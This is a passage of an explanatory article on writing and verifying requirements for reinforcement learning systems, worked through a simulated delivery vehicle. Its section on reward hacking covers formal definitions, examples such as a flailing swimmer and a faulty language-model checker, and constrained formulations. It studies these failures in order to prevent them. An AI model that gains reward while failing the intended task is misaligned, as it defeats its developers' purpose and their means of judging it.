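# Requirements for safe and trustworthy reinforcement learning systems: accuracy, robustness, verifiability and data quality

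## How reinforcement learning works and what a requirement on it looks like

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought a higher score. Engineers have applied the method to board games, robots, energy storage and self-driving vehicles, and AI companies use it to train language models. It suits tasks with a clear goal but no obvious way to reach it. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) give the example of chess, where almost nobody could write down how to win even though anyone can say what winning means.

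A requirement specifies what a system must do, under which conditions and to what measurable degree. In ordinary software, a programmer writes code to meet the requirement. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets up a training process that produces the behaviour, so someone must check afterwards whether that behaviour meets the requirement. Whether people can rely on the system depends on its accuracy and robustness, how much of it they can verify, and the quality of its data.

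### The loop of observation, action and reward

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates AMLAS-RL, a staged procedure for building the argument that a learned component is safe enough for its use. The example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that has to deliver goods. Its environment contains eight unsafe zones, which represent anything that could harm the goods, such as radiation or magnetism, and one obstacle, which ends the mission if the vehicle touches it. The vehicle, destination, zones and obstacle all start at random positions. Three rings of 16 range sensors, spaced 22.5 degrees apart, detect the destination, the zones and the obstacle. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step, even when it stands still.

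The policy is the learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. At each time step, it takes in the 48 sensor readings and outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, the speeds of the left and right wheels. The simulator then moves the vehicle and returns new readings and a reward. The reward is a single number that is positive if the vehicle has moved closer to its destination, with a small deduction for being in an unsafe zone and a large one for hitting the obstacle. One run from a starting position to an end is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. In training, an episode ends when the vehicle arrives, collides or reaches 500 steps. The developers set this limit above the energy supply to leave room for exploration. In their later tests, a run also ends when the energy runs out.

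Over hundreds of episodes, a training algorithm gradually adjusts the policy to favour actions that led to more reward. It must also keep trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know, because otherwise the policy would settle on the first behaviour that earned an acceptable reward.

The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write it as a list of six things, $(S, A, R, P, \rho_0, \gamma)$:

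- $S$ is the set of states. For the vehicle, a state is an arrangement of all the objects plus the energy left.
- $A$ is the set of actions, here the pairs of wheel speeds.
- $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $P$ gives, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state.
- $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

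"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. The policy often receives only part of the state. For example, one of the delivery vehicle's requirements is about energy, but its 48 readings do not include its energy level, so it cannot speed up in response to low energy.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is its total discounted reward, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the system starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when it first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Imrie and colleagues train the vehicle with two neural networks. The "critic" estimates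 $Q$ from experience, and the "actor" is the policy itself, which training adjusts towards actions with a high estimated $Q$.

All these values are averages over many possible episodes. A policy can have the highest achievable expected return and still occasionally drive into the obstacle, as long as returns from other episodes offset the loss.

### Where the experience comes from

Most developers of physical systems start in a simulator, because trial and error there costs little and damages nothing. The resulting policy is only as good as the simulator. The vehicle's developers could assume that the simulator matched the vehicle perfectly, because their vehicle exists only in simulation. Developers cannot assume this when they move a policy to a physical vehicle.

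Learning on the real system removes that gap but brings back the danger, because a learner has to make mistakes to learn from them. Developers therefore tend to use it for fine-tuning after simulation. A third option, offline reinforcement learning, uses only recorded data. A hospital might use it to learn a dosing policy from past treatment records. Training harms no patients, but the records cannot show what would have happened under a dose that no doctor gave.

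Language models fit the same loop. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a finished answer is an episode. The reward usually comes at the end, either from a model of human preferences or from an automatic checker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace the human judges by comparing the final result with the known answer or running the code against tests.

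### Why nobody can read the behaviour off the design

The vehicle's policy is a network of numerical weights connecting 48 inputs to two outputs, and no part of it corresponds to the requirement "keep clear of the obstacle". An inspector therefore cannot trace that requirement to specific lines of code, as they could in conventional software.

Checking the policy's outputs one by one does not help much either. Engineers can test a system that detects objects in images by counting false alarms and misses against known answers. But whether a particular wheel speed was right depends on what the vehicle does next, and engineers mostly do not know the right action for each state, which is why they use reinforcement learning to find it. Imrie and colleagues conclude that engineers have to judge whole sequences of steps. The requirements on the learned component are therefore largely the same as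 those on the system around it. They are identical for the delivery vehicle, where the policy controls everything, but would not be for a car in which the policy controls only the steering.

Zave and Jackson's classic formula from requirements engineering, $D, S \models R$, means that a machine that meets specification $S$ will satisfy requirement $R$, given domain assumptions $D$ about the world. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply it to an automatic braking system with a learned pedestrian detector. The requirement is that the car does not hit pedestrians, the specification is that it detects them and brakes, and one assumption is that the pedestrians are visible. With learned behaviour, $S$ is incomplete, because the developers choose data and settings and training determines the rest. $D$ is often only implicit. For example, a training set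 with hardly any children would amount to an unwritten assumption that pedestrians are adult-sized. When Bennaceur and colleagues varied the scenes systematically in a driving simulator, the car failed to brake properly in cases that involved children, pedestrians crossing from left to right, and bad weather. Reinforcement learning has the same problems with $S$ and $D$, although their detector is not a reinforcement learner.

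If a system's design cannot show that it meets a requirement, the data and the tests have to. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency reached this conclusion early. In a paper that Aviation Today (2021) quotes, it proposed shifting assurance towards the correctness and representativeness of the data, and towards the learning process and its verification. It said the main difficulty is guaranteeing that training on samples carries over to situations outside those samples.

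### What a requirement contains

The international standard for requirements work, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need and its constraints and conditions. For a learned system, it is useful to divide a requirement into five parts: the condition under which it applies, the behaviour, the measure, the threshold, and the evidence used to decide whether the system meets the requirement.

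Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan, in *System Requirements Definition*, use a coffee maker to show how a need becomes a requirement. People want to choose how hot their coffee is, so the requirement sets two brewing temperatures, 96 °C and 100 °C, each within 2 °C, and records where the numbers came from. Another requirement has an explicit condition: if the container is not fully in place, the machine shall not brew. They also advise writing the criteria for passing verification at the same time as the requirement, because a requirement that nobody knows how to check is usually badly worded.

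NASA's checklist *How to Write a Good Requirement* reserves "shall" for requirements and "should" for goals, and lists unverifiable words to avoid. These include "safe", "robust", "maximize" and "minimize". Avoiding the last two is awkward in reinforcement learning, because every objective is to maximise something.

For the delivery vehicle, Imrie and colleagues set three requirements. The table takes them apart.

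| | SR1: arrival | SR2: unsafe zones | SR3: collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Random placement, 250 units of energy | The same | The same |
| Behaviour | Reach the goal before energy runs out | Stay out of unsafe zones | Avoid the obstacle |
| Measure | Probability per mission | Time steps inside zones | Probability per mission |
| Threshold | At least 0.6 | At most 20 | At most 0.1 |
| Evidence | Share of simulated trials | Average over simulated trials | Share of simulated trials |

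The 0.6 comes from domain knowledge about the mission. The 20 comes from a hazard study, which found that a total of about 20 or more steps in unsafe zones during a mission put the goods at substantial risk. The collision limit exists because retrieving a damaged vehicle endangers the people who do it. The limit's published wording, which rules out a collision "on any mission with probability of 0.1", is garbled but evidently means "at most 0.1".

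SR2 has a less visible flaw. Let $c_t$ be 1 when the vehicle is in an unsafe zone at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez distinguish limits on an expected total from limits on the probability of a large total, and SR2 could be either:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le 20 \qquad \text{or} \qquad P\Big(\sum_t c_t > 20\Big) \le \epsilon$$

The developers' tests gave an average of 15.94 steps, which meets the limit on the expected total but doesn't show whether the limit on probability is met. If one mission in five spent 60 steps in the zones and the rest spent 5, the average would be 16, but a fifth of the deliveries would have had three times the permitted exposure. Since the hazard study was about the goods on a single mission, the requirement seems to have needed the limit on probability, with a stated value for $\epsilon$.

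The same example shows how a requirement differs from a goal, a training signal and a test result. The original task description said that the vehicle should minimise its time in unsafe zones. This is a goal, because it gives a direction but no result would count as failing it. The reward function, with its deductions for zones and collisions, is a training signal. It does not state that collisions may happen in at most one mission in ten, and a policy can score well on it while failing the purpose behind it, which is known as reward hacking. A test result describes only past trials. The developers ran 1,000 trials and the vehicle arrived in 60.2% of them, but SR1 is about the probability of success on future missions, and a result that close to the threshold is compatible with a true probability slightly below 0.6.

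### Accuracy, robustness, verifiability and data quality

- *Accuracy* is how well the system does its task under the conditions in its specification, by a stated measure.
- *Robustness* is how well that performance holds up under a stated set of disturbances or changes.
- *Verifiability* is whether someone can show, by an available method and at an acceptable cost, that a stated property of the system holds.
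- *Data quality* is how well the experience used for training and testing fits the intended use: whether it is correct, relevant, balanced and complete enough.

The cost clause under verifiability matters in practice because some requirements are expensive to check. SWEBOK's *Software Requirements*, a chapter of a standard guide to software engineering, notes that checking a call centre's throughput may mean building a simulation first.

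A system can have any one of the four properties without the others, and the published delivery vehicle comes close to having only accuracy. In 500 trials with random placement, a separate verification team found that it arrived in 60.8% of missions and spent an average of 15.51 steps in unsafe zones. In 250 trials that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, arrivals fell to 57.6% and time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps. Arrivals in these trials were only six missions short of the threshold, which could be chance, but the time in unsafe zones missed the requirement more clearly. Imrie and colleagues recommend revisiting the training and testing plans, so the data are also in doubt. The team's formal check used a simplified statistical model of the vehicle's behaviour, so it did not prove anything about the network itself.

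In three other cases, all hypothetical, the vehicle meets one requirement but often fails to reach its goal. In the first, a faulty simulator produces a network that makes the vehicle spin on the spot. Its performance is perfectly robust because it never arrives, with or without noisy sensors or a start beside the obstacle. In the second, a single rule, "both wheels full ahead", replaces the network. Anyone can prove that this vehicle never drives in reverse, which matters for some cargo, but it arrives only when the goal lies straight ahead, and a nudge at the start makes it miss even then. In the third, the developers have excellent data from a faithful simulator, with starting positions spread over every situation the vehicle will meet, but they stop training far too early. The resulting network is opaque and reaches the goal in perhaps three missions out of ten from open ground, and in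 none from beside the obstacle.

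## Why the reward function is not the requirement

Training optimizes a system only against its reward function. If the developers leave a requirement out of that function or give it the wrong weight, stating it correctly in the requirements document does not correct the error during training. The delivery vehicle example shows how much the reward function and the requirements can differ, even when a careful team writes both.

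### The vehicle's reward, term by term

At each time step, the vehicle that Imrie and colleagues trained receives the reward

$$R_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) - 0.1\,c_t - 10\,k_t$$

Here $D_t$ is the distance to the goal after step $t$, and $\beta$ is a constant. The term $c_t$ is 1 inside an unsafe zone and 0 elsewhere, and $k_t$ is 1 if the vehicle hits the obstacle. The published formula subtracts penalties that are already negative, so as written, a crash earns 10 points. The trained vehicle mostly avoids the obstacle, so the error is probably in the paper, not the code.

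Over a whole mission of $T$ steps, without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t = \beta\,(D_0 - D_T) - 0.1\,N - 10\,K$$

$N$ is the number of steps in unsafe zones, and $K$ is 1 if the mission ended in a crash. The progress term depends only on where the vehicle starts and where it stops. A straight run and a long detour between the same two points get the same progress reward, because moving a metre away from the goal subtracts exactly as much as moving a metre back adds.

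SR1 requires the vehicle to arrive before its energy runs out, but the reward formula does not include energy. Training episodes could last 500 steps, so a vehicle that arrived at step 400 received its full progress reward, although on a real mission it would have run out of energy at step 250. Discounting reduces the value of later progress only gradually. With $\gamma = 0.99$, progress at step 251 is worth 1% less than progress at step 250, but a vehicle that has not arrived by step 250 fails SR1. The formula also gives no bonus for arrival, so a vehicle that stops 10 centimetres short of the goal fails the mission but loses only $0.1\beta$ of reward.

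The reward function does not capture SR2's limit of 20 steps either. The 21st step in a zone reduces the reward by 0.1, just as the first does.

The two penalties also set an exchange rate. One zone step costs as much as a 1% chance of a crash, since 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and none of the three requirements mentions such a rate. In the developers' tests the vehicle averaged 15.94 zone steps and crashed in about 7.6% of missions, so its penalties came to roughly 1.59 + 0.76 = 2.35 per mission. A policy with 12.94 zone steps and crashes in 10.6% of missions would pay the same 2.35 and break SR3. (A crash also cuts off whatever progress was still to come, which makes it somewhat dearer in practice.)

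The reward function can still be a good one. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, point out that a reward can either define the task or provide "bread crumbs" that help the learner find a solution. The progress term does the latter. If the vehicle earned a reward only on arrival, it would wander for many episodes before receiving any signal. But because the developers shaped the function to make learning easier, it is not a reliable statement of what the vehicle must do.

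The reward is also a poor basis for judging whether the vehicle meets the requirement. So is the average of 15.94 zone steps, because it doesn't show how many missions exceed 20. Since the count cannot be negative, Markov's inequality caps the share of missions with 21 or more zone steps at 15.94/21, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 76%. Only the counts from individual missions can show what it is. The test plan already had the team recording zone time across its 1,000 trials, so reporting the share above 20 would have taken almost no extra work.

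### Reward hacking

A mismatch between reward and purpose does harm when a policy can gain reward while getting worse at the job. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this idea its first formal definition. They call the function that training maximises the proxy, and the function that captures what people want the true reward. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, in a given environment and for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

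$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such policies exist, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, and the pair is unhackable.

Their simple example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. A robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so the two functions rank these policies in opposite orders. If the proxy rewarded cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward would be an unhackable pair, even though the proxy would still omit the kitchen. In this example, omissions are harmless as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room the proxy includes.

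Such omissions are harmless only under narrow conditions. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, in an environment with finitely many states and actions, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, and two such sums with different weights will rank some pair of policies differently. Useful unhackable proxies always exist when the policies are restricted to a finite list, but restricting them to those that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not help.

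The definition is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues themselves say. It counts a pair as hackable even when the only disagreement involves some excellent behaviour that earns little proxy reward and that training would never find. Hackability also does not guarantee that hacking will occur. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser test relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy qualifies for the test if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, as average speed does with short commutes. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy then achieves less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its repair method rules out hacking in that sense.

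The looser test answers a practical question, whether optimisation left people worse off than before. It does not tell anyone whether a system is acceptable. A delivery vehicle could improve on its base policy in every respect and still crash in 15% of missions. Both definitions also assume that a true reward function exists somewhere, even if nobody has written it down, and a list of thresholds is not obviously a function of that kind. (For language models, a faulty checker can open the same gap between score and purpose.)

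### Stating requirements outside the reward

The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps the reward for the task and moves each safety concern into a cost with its own limit. In the form that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give, the learner has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le \epsilon_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

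where $J_{c_i}$ is some statistic of the $i$-th cost and $\epsilon_i$ is its limit. For the vehicle, the reward would consist of progress alone. Zone steps and collisions would become two costs, and nobody would have to decide how many of the one are worth one of the other. Training algorithms typically still combine reward and costs with weights, but they adjust the weights as they go, raising the weight on a cost while the policy exceeds its limit.

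Safety then depends mostly on the choice of statistic. The most common choice is the expected total cost, which suits SR3 exactly. A collision ends the mission, so it can happen at most once, and the expected number of collisions equals the probability of a collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses the same argument to turn a limit on failure probability into a limit on expected cost. This equality need not hold for SR2, because a single mission can include several zone steps. The table states SR2 in five ways, with an illustrative tolerance of 5%.

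| Form | SR2 in that form | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[N] \le 20$ | One mission in ten with 200 zone steps, if the others have none |
| Failure probability | $P(N > 20) \le 0.05$ | One mission in twenty over the limit, by any amount |
| Almost-sure limit | $P(N \le 20) = 1$ | No mission over the limit, but a vehicle that refuses to enter any zone and never arrives |
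| Conditional value at risk | Mean of $N$ over the worst 5% of missions at most 20 | One mission in a hundred with 60 zone steps, if the next-worst four average 10 |
| Temporal logic | $P_{\ge 0.95}[\,G\,(n \le 20)\,]$, where $n$ counts zone steps so far | The same missions as the failure probability |

Discounting can make the expected-cost version of the requirement meaningless. Many algorithms discount costs as well as rewards, and with $\gamma = 0.95$ the discounted total of a cost of 1 per step is at most $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. A vehicle that parked in an unsafe zone for its whole mission would therefore satisfy a limit of 20. A requirement of "at most 20" in this form has to state the discount factor too, or set it to 1.

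Some methods derive a bound on failure probability from an expected cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a robot that should avoid unsafe states for $T+1$ steps. Each unsafe state has a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$, each safe state has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$, and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, this keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below $\delta$, and the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot be larger than that number. The converse does not hold, because a policy with rare but long violations can meet the probability bound and still exceed the cost limit. Applying the same reasoning to SR2 gives a very strict limit on the average. To guarantee by Markov's inequality that at most 5% of missions reach 21 zone steps, the vehicle would have to average no more than 1.05 zone steps, compared with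 the 15.94 it achieved.

Of the formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the almost-sure limit is closest to the wording of SR2, which rules out a long stay without giving a probability. Whether the vehicle can meet this limit depends on the other requirements. SR1 requires arrival on only 60% of missions, so the vehicle may abandon a mission whenever zones surround the goal. If SR1 required 99%, the two requirements might well be incompatible.

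Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. A probability bound limits how many missions exceed the limit, while conditional value at risk also reflects how far they exceed it. If the worst 5% of missions average at most 20 zone steps, then at most 5% can exceed 20, so conditional value at risk is the stricter measure at the same percentage. It suits hazards that get worse with exposure, such as radiation. The probability bound fits better for goods that are ruined after 20 steps, because further steps do no more damage.

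Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its main operators are $G$ ("at every step from now on"), $F$ ("at some step") and $U$ ("until"). A probabilistic version adds bounds on how likely a statement is to hold. SR3 becomes $P_{\le 0.1}[F\ \text{collision}]$. SR1 becomes $P_{\ge 0.6}[\neg\text{collision}\ U^{<250}\ \text{goal}]$, which means that the vehicle reaches the goal before step 250 without colliding, with probability at least 0.6. A model checker can test whether a mathematical model of the system satisfies formulas like these.

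The logic's advantage over a probability bound is that it can express order and timing. SR2 forbids the vehicle to be in an unsafe zone "for longer than 20 timesteps", which could mean 20 in total or 20 in a row, and a formula would have to specify which. The hazard study refers to a cumulative total. If the limit applied only to consecutive timesteps, a vehicle that left the zone for one step after every 20 could spend 239 of its 250 steps inside.

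Requirements written this precisely can still be wrong. Imrie and colleagues number the vehicle's situations, with 2 for a collision and 3 for arrival, but swap the two numbers in their formulas. As printed, the formulas require a collision on at least 60% of missions and arrival on at most 10%. Their third formula calculates the expected time in unsafe zones but sets no limit on it, so the formal version of SR2 omits the number 20. The reported results show that the team checked what it meant to check, but a reviewer who read only the formulas would have approved a vehicle that collides on most missions.

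Temporal logic also gives a coarse score when used as a training objective. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the value of a policy under a logical formula as the probability that a trajectory satisfies the formula. A mission with 21 zone steps then counts the same as one with 200, and an agent early in training that fails every time learns nothing from failing less badly. This is a good reason to train with a shaped reward and use the formula to judge the result.

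### Whether one reward could express them all

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If every requirement could likewise be rewritten as a reward, keeping the two apart would only be a convenience. Much of the debate about the hypothesis concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the present step.

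Abel and colleagues show that no Markov reward can express some tasks. Suppose a system has two states and two actions, and its designer accepts exactly the two policies that use a different action in each state. A reward that makes both policies optimal makes both actions optimal in both states, so the two policies that repeat a single action, which the designer wanted to exclude, also become optimal. The same problem arises on a grid when the task is to always move in the same direction and any direction will do. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies for very small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, no Markov reward could express some of these sets. They provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports when none does.

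Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study requirements closer to the vehicle's. They prove that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several objectives only if that rule amounts to a fixed weighted sum. "Maximise arrivals, provided that zone time stays under its limit" is not a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. They prove a similar result for risk aversion, so the standard formulas economists use for it have no equivalent Markovian reward. A third class of requirement concerns what the system could do, as in "always be able to return to the start". Any one environment has a reward for such a task, but no single reward works in all environments, and writing the reward for one environment amounts to listing by hand every state from which return is possible.

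How much this proves depends on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate concede that a Markov reward can always make a given deterministic policy optimal, if the task is just that one fixed policy. They set this sense aside because training on hard problems seldom finds the optimum, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. Their argument is convincing for the delivery vehicle, whose developers had to choose among imperfect candidates. A simpler objection is that a designer who already knew the right policy would not need to learn it.

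The main reply is that the state can be enlarged with memory. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences over whole histories. If these preferences obey the four classical axioms of expected utility, every history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and the reward for a new event $t$ can be the change it makes, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, roughly that adding the same event to the front of two histories only scales the difference between their utilities. The preferences in the two-state puzzle violate this axiom, but including the system's earlier choice in the state resolves the puzzle. Memory also resolves the paper's example of risk aversion, in which the best action depends on whether an earlier gamble paid off.

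The repair for SR2 is easy to build. It adds the counter $n$ to the vehicle's state and applies a penalty when $n$ goes from 20 to 21. The expected penalty is then proportional to the probability of exceeding the limit, which the original reward could not represent. Reward machines do this kind of bookkeeping in general. They are small automata that change internal state as events occur and give rewards accordingly. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that they cannot express conditions on infinite sequences, as temporal logic can, but that hardly matters for a mission of 250 steps. A harsher variant, which *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) attributes to Sootla and colleagues, targets the almost-sure limit by tracking the remaining cost budget and setting the reward to minus infinity once the policy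 has exceeded it.

A reward function cannot express a limit on an average across missions, however much history it takes into account. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained problems can violate the classical axioms of independence and continuity, and an example with invented numbers for the vehicle illustrates the violation of independence. A direct policy arrives on 90% of missions with an average of 30 zone steps, and a cautious one arrives on 70% with an average of 10. If the average is limited to 20, only the cautious policy is allowed. Suppose the operator now tosses a coin before each mission and, on heads, runs a timid third policy that arrives on 60% of missions with an average of 4 zone steps. The direct mixture arrives on 75% of missions with an average of 17 zone steps, and the cautious mixture on 65% with an average of 7. Both meet the limit, so the direct mixture is now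 preferred. Mixing the same third policy into both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence. An expected score cannot reverse in this way, because the coin toss halves the difference between the two policies' scores without changing its sign.

The timid missions do not make the goods on the direct ones any safer, so a safety engineer should not accept them as compensation, and SR2 is better stated per mission than as an average. SR3, by contrast, limits how often people have to go out and retrieve a damaged vehicle, so its collision limit of one mission in ten should be averaged over missions. A requirement of this kind has to remain a constraint. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) solves such problems by adding the weights on the constraints to the state and updating them while the policy runs. This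 method works where every fixed combination of rewards fails, by keeping the constraints and giving up the single fixed reward.

Memory must also be kept up to date after deployment. The vehicle would need its zone count during real missions, and its 48 readings do not include one, though it could probably work the count out from its range sensors. Other systems have no such substitute. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that a policy that depends on its accumulated rewards still needs a source of rewards once it is in use. The paper discusses a learned model of the reward as one such source, but that model is another component that can be wrong.

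The reply therefore works for many requirements on single missions but not for limits on rates. Even where it works, someone still has to choose the size of the penalty. If the penalty is too small, the vehicle exceeds the limit more often than the requirement allows, and if it is too large, the vehicle hardly moves. To tell which has happened, the team has to compare the result with a threshold that is not part of the reward.

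### Reward reports

The vehicle's formula does not record why a crash carries a penalty of 10 or which reading of SR2 the developers had in mind, so these choices are easy to lose. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard document for recording them, the reward report. Its six sections cover the system and its context, the intent of the optimisation, the effects on different stakeholders, the implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance. A change-log at the end records how the system and its objective develop after release. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a summary of the white paper behind the proposal, recommends such a report for any real-world reinforcement learning system.

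The section on intent could help catch some mistakes before training starts. Lambert and colleagues describe an agent that should cross a maze but avoids the task because its reward only encourages it to keep the time short. If "reach the far side" were written next to that reward, a colleague would have a fair chance of noticing the problem. The change-log covers effects that designers could hardly have predicted. For example, a news recommender that maximises clicks may lead editors to write more sensational headlines. This changes the articles it has to choose from, but no term in its reward covers that change.

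Imrie and colleagues already ask developers to record the reward function, and any separate cost function, in a development log. A reward report for their vehicle would also explain where the 0.1 and the 10 came from, what discount factor applies, whether SR2 limits the average across missions or each single mission, and that energy is left to testing because the reward omits it. If an engineer later doubled the crash penalty to 20, a zone step would count as much as a 0.5% chance of a crash instead of 1%, and the next team could see in the log when and why the trade-off changed.

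There is little evidence so far that such reports help. Lambert and colleagues offer a template and a few worked examples, including the film recommender MovieLens, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero and a hypothetical controller for merging traffic. These show that people can complete the template, but not that doing so has prevented a failure. Reports also don't enforce anything, so a team can document a bad trade-off without fixing it.

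## Accuracy: measuring success where there is no list of right answers

Once a team has written its requirements down, it has to measure whether the system meets them. For a program that classifies images, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct. This can be calculated because every image has a right answer to compare with, but even then accuracy can be misleading. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could score about as well by always answering "no melanoma".

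The delivery vehicle's actions have no list of right answers, partly because their effects are delayed and partly because several actions may be acceptable. The vehicle can pass the obstacle on the left or the right, and a test that marked only "left" as correct would fail a good run on the right.

The policy's own actions also determine which situations it encounters next. Suppose a team recorded an expert driver and found that the vehicle's policy chose the expert's action in 99% of the recorded states. If its errors were independent, it would match the expert at every step in only about 8% of 250-step missions, since $0.99^{250} \approx 0.08$. Any departure could also take the vehicle to a state the expert never visited, where the 99% figure no longer applies.

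### Five meanings of accuracy

Engineers and researchers therefore measure other things, and they may call any of the following five "accuracy".

| Meaning | Definition | For the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of episodes that meet a stated criterion | Share of missions that arrive before the energy runs out |
| Expected return | $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G]$, the average total reward | Average progress minus penalties |
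| Regret | $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$, the shortfall from the best policy $\pi^*$ | Unknown, because nobody has found the best policy |
| Value error | $\hat{Q}(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$ | Gap between the critic's predictions and the returns that follow |
| Simulator fidelity | Closeness of the simulated transition probabilities $\hat{P}$ to the real $P$ | Perfect, by assumption |

Of the five, only the success rate corresponds directly to SR1, the requirement to arrive in at least 60% of missions. Regret adds how much better the vehicle could have been. In the developers' test, Imrie and colleagues found that successful missions ended with an average of 161 of the 250 units of energy left, so they took about 89 steps. Some 60% of missions arrived and 8% ended in a collision, which leaves roughly a third that ran out of energy. A vehicle that typically needs 89 steps, yet cannot finish a third of its missions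 in 250, is probably getting stuck somewhere. If a better policy could complete nearly all of them, the vehicle could satisfy SR1 and still fall almost 40 points short of what is possible. (In research on learning itself, regret often means the shortfall added up over every training episode, which matters if the training happens on real roads.)

Errors in the critic's value estimates matter only through their effect on the policy. A critic that overestimated every value by 10 would predict badly but still rank the actions in the right order. But if the estimates are wrong beside the obstacle, they can cause the actor to learn to crash, even if they are right on average. Similarly, a simulator error in a place the vehicle never visits does no harm, while a slight error in how the wheels grip affects every step.

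The measures can also contradict each other. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained several algorithms on Swimmer, a simulated body in a water-like fluid. The body can learn to curl up and flail without properly swimming, which earns a return of about 130. In the same tests, the widely used algorithm PPO averaged 107, and DDPG, the algorithm that trained the delivery vehicle, averaged 31. Flailing therefore earns a higher return than either average even though it fails as swimming, a failure that Henderson and colleagues could see only in video replays. They recommend that researchers show a policy's behavior as well as its return.

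### What 602 arrivals in 1,000 trials establish

The vehicle arrived in 602 of its 1,000 test missions, and another 1,000 random missions would have given a somewhat different count. If the trials are independent, the standard error of an observed share $\hat{p}$ in $n$ trials is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.602 \times 0.398}{1000}} \approx 0.0155$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 57.2% to 63.2%. If the team repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. The 60% threshold lies near the middle of this interval, so the test does not establish whether the vehicle meets SR1.

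How many trials would settle the matter depends on the margin. To show with 95% one-sided confidence that a true rate $p$ is above 0.6, the team needs about

$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\, p(1-p)}{(p-0.6)^2}$$

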